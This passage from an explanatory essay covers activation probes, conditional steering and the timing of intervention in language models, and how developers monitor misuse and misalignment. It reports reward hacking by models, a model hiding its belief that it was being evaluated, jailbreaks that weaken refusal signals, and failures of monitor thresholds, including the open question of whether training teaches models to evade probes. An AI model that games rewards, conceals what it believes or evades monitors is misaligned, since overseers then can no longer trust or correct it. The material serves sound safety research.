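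The rolling-window probe averages over ten tokens at a time and uses the highest average, which is 4 in both prompts. This fixes the dilution, but longer prompts give harmless text more chances to score high by chance. One variant, which used only the highest-scoring tokens, caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Another solution is to train on long prompts, which lowered an attention probe's overall error to 2.38% but took 22 times the training resources.

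In Kramár and colleagues' main results, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro had lower overall errors (2.04% and 2.21%) than any probe. These results don't support their claim that one version of the rolling-window probe outperforms all the language models. The best probes were nearly as good and cost far less money. All the classifiers did badly on some kinds of attack, and the rolling-window probe missed a quarter of the attacks that built up over several turns.

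#### False alarms

The rolling-window probe has a false-alarm rate of 0.7%. If a service receives a million ordinary prompts and 100 attacks, the probe would raise 7,000 false alarms and catch 91 attacks. Only one alarm in 78 would be real, so a developer can't block users on the basis of an alarm.

Google DeepMind tested a cascade with two thresholds on a probe's score. The system lets a prompt through if the score is low, flags it if the score is high and sends it to a language model if the score is in between. With Gemini 2.5 Flash judging about 8% of the prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either classifier alone, though the error bars overlap. The second stage takes far longer than the time available within a forward pass, so it can prevent an answer only if the system holds the reply back.

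The thresholds are a source of error too. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* sets them from runs known to be normal. If the threshold is the highest score among m such runs, and a fraction f of all normal runs would exceed it, then the chance that none of the m did is (1 − f)^m. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for the false-alarm rate:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

The limit is 4.2% with 69 runs and 12.2% with 23. The study set no threshold on the data set with 23 normal runs, because even the strictest one could not guarantee a rate below 10%.

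The limit on false alarms holds only if later runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, a threshold with a calculated limit of 8.9% produced false alarms on 18.7% of normal test runs. A slightly stricter threshold, the second-highest of 100 scores instead of the fifth-highest, produced none. A large group of normal runs must have scored between the two thresholds. When so many scores are close to the threshold, a small change in the runs being monitored can make the monitor useless.

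#### Other developers' monitors

According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a research digest, Anthropic's probes instead read all the layers. They cover both the user's request and the model's reply, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe that needs the last layer can't trigger a change earlier in the same pass, but Anthropic's design evidently doesn't require this, because the system has many later chances to step in during a reply.

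OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes how the company monitors its own agents for misaligned behaviour. Activation probes are "Layer 0" of the system, followed by a model that reviews what the agents do, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. These layers are stages of review, not transformer layers. Here too, the fast reading determines what is examined in the slower stages.

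The interpretability company Goodfire has built probes for reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a task without doing what the task was for, such as by copying hidden answers. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports the behaviour in 50–96% of runs, depending on the benchmark and which of three open models was used. Goodfire found a direction for reward hacking by comparing average internal states on simple, artificial code examples. The same direction was active on web text about computer makers who tune a chip for the speed test, which suggests that it represents the general idea of gaming a measure and not a quirk of the code.

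The probes caught cases that a monitor reading the model's written reasoning had missed. Goodfire suggests using them to pause a run while the model is still cheating. But where at least half of all runs contain reward hacking, a probe that flagged every run would be right at least half the time. The most important figure for such a probe is therefore the number of honest runs it flags.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic has come to regard internal monitoring as urgent because its recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Monitoring only the text therefore reveals less of what leads to an action. OpenAI has similarly reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In Lindsey's view, this makes it more important to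 improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates activations into words. The tool starts as two copies of the model being studied. The first learns to turn an activation into a description, and the second learns to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more of the activation's content the description must contain. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so.

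This tool gives far more information than a yes-or-no probe, but it is too slow to fit in the window. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that it writes hundreds of tokens to interpret a single state. At 30 milliseconds per token, 200 tokens would take 6 seconds. The descriptions also depend on the chosen layer, and some of their details are made up.

### Steering only when a condition is met

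A steering vector normally affects every prompt. If a developer adds a vector for refusal, the model refuses more harmful requests, but it also refuses harmless ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* by letting one reading of the model's state decide whether to add the vector. In simplified form, the rule is

h′ = h + αv if cos(s, c) > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

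Here s is the state at the layer used for reading, and c is a condition vector, a direction that represents a type of prompt, such as a harmful request. Steering applies only if the cosine similarity of s and c exceeds the threshold θ. It adds αv, a scaled steering vector such as one for refusal, to h, the state at the layer being steered.

In a toy case with two numbers per state, let c be (1, 0) and the threshold θ be 0.7. A prompt with state (4, 3) has a cosine of 4/5 = 0.8 with c, so the system adds the refusal vector. A prompt with state (3, 4) has a cosine of 0.6, so the model runs unchanged. The cosine check and the vector addition are both simple enough for the 9-millisecond window.

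The same kind of condition could control other interventions, such as changing the dimension that determines whether Llama answers from the context or from memory, or adjusting the router scores of selected experts. In the systems that Google DeepMind and OpenAI describe, a reading that crosses the threshold triggers a closer review instead of a steering vector. A false alarm then uses some extra computation instead of spoiling a legitimate answer.

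#### Reading layers and steering layers

Conditional steering can work within one forward pass only if the vector is added at a later layer than the one the probe reads. Whether this is possible depends on the model and the behaviour. In Qwen2.5-3B, Zavattari and colleagues could read the decision well before they could change it, so a system could read it at layer 20 and still have eight layers before the best point to steer.

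An intervention can fail because it comes too early as well as too late, if the components that respond to it are in a narrow band of layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, interventions became useful only several layers after the choice had become readable.

In the multimodal model that recognises emotions, steering worked best one layer before probe accuracy levelled off. A system that waited for the most accurate probe reading would therefore miss the best layer for steering in that pass. It could instead use a slightly less accurate reading from a few layers earlier, or apply the steering vector while the model processes the next token.

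#### Harmfulness and refusal

A conditional system also has to detect the right property. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that models represent a request's harmfulness and their refusal of it along two separate directions. The harmfulness signal was clearest at the last token of the user's request, and the refusal signal was clearest a few tokens later, at the end of the fixed markers that separate the request from the reply.

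When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to a harmless request, the model treated the request as harmful, even when they worded the question so that agreeing, rather than refusing, meant the request was harmful. Adding the refusal direction made the model refuse without a corresponding change in its judgement of the request.

Some jailbreak prompts weakened the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal largely intact. A monitor that reads the harmfulness signal could therefore detect cases that one reading the refusal signal would miss. The harmfulness signal also appears earlier in the text, which gives the monitor a lead of several token positions as well as several layers. Under these prompts, the model represents the request as harmful, but that alone doesn't determine what it does next.

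#### A readable property that the model doesn't use

The warning from Barez and colleagues about information that no later layer uses matters much more for steering than for monitoring. A misuse monitor needs a state that reliably indicates a dangerous request, whether or not the model uses that information. In the cases Zhao and colleagues describe, the monitor is useful because the model represents the request as harmful but still complies.

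Steering along a direction that the model doesn't use has no effect. In *Detection Without Correction*, for example, probes on five models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters detected false answers with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.73, but steering corrected none of the answers. A state that differs between true and false answers may only reflect how uncertain the model is. Steering it towards "true" can't supply a fact that the model never learned, so there may have been no layer at which steering could correct these models' answers.

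#### Late revision and further training

Later layers can also reverse a preference that an early probe has read correctly. Suppose there are two possible answers, a probe identifies the one the model currently favours 95% of the time, and later layers reverse that preference 10% of the time. The probe then predicts the final answer 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of the time. In Qwen2.5, middle layers temporarily favour the wrong answer on some questions, so a system that corrected this preference might disrupt a computation that would have reached the right answer on its own.

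This affects probes that predict the next token more than probes that classify the prompt. Whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack doesn't depend on what the last layers do. To predict the model's behaviour, a developer should train the probe on what the model finally did rather than on the answer a lens shows at the same layer.

Training can also move or remove the signal. When Deng penalised wrong readings in the middle layers, most of the temporary lean disappeared while the answers stayed right, so a probe for that lean would have lost most of its signal. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always do this, since the signals for unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues found using base Gemma still controlled refusals in the chat version. Training that rewards a model for behaviour the probe is supposed to catch is more worrying. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January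 2026* notes that neither Anthropic's nor Google DeepMind's work on misuse probes tests whether reinforcement learning would teach a model to avoid them.

### Acting between tokens

For most purposes, a developer may not need to monitor or steer a model within a forward pass. A reply takes hundreds of passes, and after each one the server can stop the model, consult a second model or change the next pass. Even a dangerous token, such as one that completes a command, has no effect until other software runs the command. In those cases, the depth at which one token becomes irreversible matters less than how early in a reply the model commits to its content.

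#### The sentence that settles the answer

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured when models that write out their reasoning commit to an answer. They cut off the reasoning after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence as the probability of the answer's most likely first token. The "commitment boundary" is the sentence that raises this confidence most. For example, if confidence after each of five sentences is 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.90 and 0.92, the boundary is the fourth sentence.

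Like the hard decision layer, this boundary exists by definition. But in gpt-oss-20b the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second-largest, so the change was abrupt. The boundary came after 43–68% of the reasoning in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task, and after 13–23% in a Gemma 4 model. The study excluded questions the model could answer correctly without reasoning and questions where reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer by less than 0.5, so these figures describe cases where reasoning clearly helped.

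In gpt-oss-20b, the reasoning on one set of mathematical problems averaged about 300 tokens when the model went straight to its final answer, and nearly 700 when it considered other answers first. If the model commits to its answer halfway through the reasoning, about 150 to 350 tokens remain. At 30 milliseconds per token, that leaves about 4.5 to 10 seconds, at least 500 times as long as the window inside a single forward pass. A second model would have time to write a verdict, and a person would have time to press a button, but probably not to read much first.

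Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary "epiphenomenal", meaning it has no influence on the answer. To test this, they changed numbers in the reasoning on competition problems. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed 20% of those after it.

The difference is large, but the comparison favours the paper's conclusion because the model in the second condition could still read the intact reasoning that had led to the answer. In the first condition, it had only the damaged part. Altering half of the numbers after the boundary changed 28% of the answers. The later text usually has no effect when the model writes it undisturbed, but the model does read it, so the answer can still change after the boundary.

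They also trained probes to detect from the model's activations when it had reached its final answer. On the mathematical problems, the probe for gpt-oss-20b fired within two sentences after the boundary in 92% of cases and too early in 6%. For Gemma, the figures were 62% and 16%, and the probe missed the boundary in 25%. On other kinds of task, up to about a fifth of the probe firings for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-14B came too early.

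Stopping the reasoning when the probe responded cut its tokens by 35–55% on the mathematical problems, with little loss of accuracy. This intervention between tokens works, but it is meant to keep the answer the model has already reached, and changing that answer is harder.

#### Moving the preference without changing the answer

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* used shorter replies, in which Qwen3-4B had to write several lines before giving a verdict of "yes" or "no". At each token, the study calculated how strongly the model would favour one answer if the verdict came next:

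δ = log(probability of continuing with "yes") − log(probability of continuing with "no")

Each probability includes the alternative wordings of that answer. A δ of 2 means an 88% preference for "yes" over "no", and a δ of −2 means the same preference for "no". The model counts as committed from the first token where it favours its eventual answer at least this strongly, provided the favoured answer doesn't change between that token and the verdict.

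When the model had to determine whether the sum of four numbers was even, its verdict appeared after 43 tokens on average, and its preference had settled 17 tokens earlier. When it had to compare two sums, the verdict appeared after 37 tokens and the preference had settled 31 tokens earlier, near the start of the reply. At 30 milliseconds per token, these leads are about 0.5 and 0.9 seconds.

Part of the lead may come from the format. If the model has already written out the sum, anyone can tell whether it is even, and the remaining tokens only introduce the verdict. A replication that detected the first visible answer more cleanly found a shorter lead, though still a positive one. A live monitor can't use the definition directly, because it depends on what happens later. The study found rules that could predict the final answer during a reply, but they don't mark exactly the same point as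 the definition.

The preference does not indicate that the answer is right. In the comparison task, 16% of the answers were wrong, and in eight of the wrong replies the model had settled on its answer an average of 19 tokens before giving it. A monitor could detect what the model is about to answer, but it would need other information to determine whether to intervene.

A probe at layer 21 of 36 estimated δ with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 when it was trained and tested on the same format. It did worse on formats it had not seen, especially when the wording of the prompt changed. Training on several formats together worked well, so the information was present in all of them, but not along one fixed direction. A steering vector taken from one kind of prompt might therefore not have the intended effect on another.

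The study's small steering experiment changed the model's activations and measured δ again. The preference shifted, but the model didn't reliably change its final answer. The changes may have been too small to move δ past zero. Alternatively, the model may have worked out the same preference again, since every later pass can read the original question and the text already written. The steering would then have worked at one token and lost its effect over the next few, much as the effect of a change at one layer can fade in later layers. Repeating the intervention at every token until the verdict would help distinguish these explanations.
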